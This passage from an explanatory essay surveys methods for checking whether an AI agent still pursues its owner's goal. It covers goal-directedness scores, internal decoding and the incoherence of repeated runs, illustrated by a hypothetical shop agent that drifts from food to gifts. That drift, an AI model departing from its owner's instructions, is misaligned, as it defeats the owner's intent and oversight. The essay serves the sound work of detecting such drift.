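MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we are justified in saying a system has a goal when this helps us predict what it does. Their score compares predictions based on the goal with random guesses:

Score = average log-probability of the actions, predicted from the goal − average log-probability under random guessing

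In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the cheese's position gives the move toward it an 80% chance, so the average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

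A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its movements just as well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative in such cases. Otherwise, an agent that worked steadily to empty the grocery's shelves would look as goal-directed as one that kept them full.

The score has a version of the endpoint problem because it depends heavily on which variables the evaluator chooses. The grocery agent's behaviour after October is much easier to predict from gift sales than from the supply of milk. If the evaluator lets the goal be anything, including the agent's own actions, any agent that behaves predictably gets the maximum score.

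Reaching an easy goal is also weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. In a simulated grid, a perfect agent's score fell as the researchers enlarged the goal area, because more kinds of behaviour would have reached it. Profit is a similarly broad goal, so a profitable year is weak evidence of what the agent was aiming for.

Arghal and colleagues doubt that behaviour alone can show what goal an agent has. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability, and an agent with a different goal may follow instructions while doing so serves that goal. They therefore also examined the internal activity of the model that navigated the mazes. They could decode a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as some of the agent's upcoming moves. A similar method might one day show whether the grocery's instructions still influenced the model in October, but a year of running a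 shop is much harder to decode than a small maze.

### Do repeated runs fail in the same way?

All the evidence so far could come from a single trajectory. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead ran models on the same task many times, usually at least 30, to see whether they failed in a consistent way. They divide the error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance is the spread of the results around their average. Their measure of incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

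Suppose the owner wants the whole stock budget to go to food, a target of 1, and the agent spends 0.4 of it on food in each of five runs. The bias is 0.6 and the variance is 0, so the error is 0.6² = 0.36 and the incoherence is 0. If the agent instead spends everything on food in two runs and nothing on food in the other three, the average is still 0.4, but the variance is 0.24. The error is then 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, and the incoherence is 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.4.

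Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. Longer runs tend to come from harder tasks, so they also compared runs of the same task. Runs with more actions than the median were still more incoherent, although their average scores were similar. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

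This makes one coherent trajectory weaker evidence of a stable goal. Each of the three shops that abandoned food might have a well-connected causal map, with the change traced to mugs in one, candles in another and a broken fridge in the third. An evaluator would have to compare them with the other two runs to see that the same agent, with the same instructions, often keeps its goal.

Consistent failure doesn't prove that an agent has the wrong goal either, since an agent that always orders too little milk may just be bad at arithmetic. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with definite right answers, because bias is only defined relative to a target. To measure bias in the grocery example, an evaluator would first have to turn "everyday food on the shelves" into a number.

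### What each approach needs

All of these methods could miss the first shop's change of direction if the evaluator replaced the owner's food goal with something easier to measure.

| Approach | What it needs besides the log | How it could miss the gift shop |
|---|---|---|
| Arjmandi | An agent whose plans a program keeps and checks | The program takes its plan from the October note |
| Shen and colleagues | Many replays to train the steering agent | Training rewards the December balance |
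| Everitt and colleagues | Separate tests of the agent's abilities | The result is profit |
| MacDermott and colleagues | The ability to try out other behaviour in the same environment | The candidate goal is gift sales |
| Hägele and colleagues | Dozens of runs of the same task | The target is a bank balance |

The owner of a real shop has one log and cannot run the year again. Of these methods, only an already trained steering agent could work from that log alone. Her other option is to have someone read the log and compare it with the January instructions.
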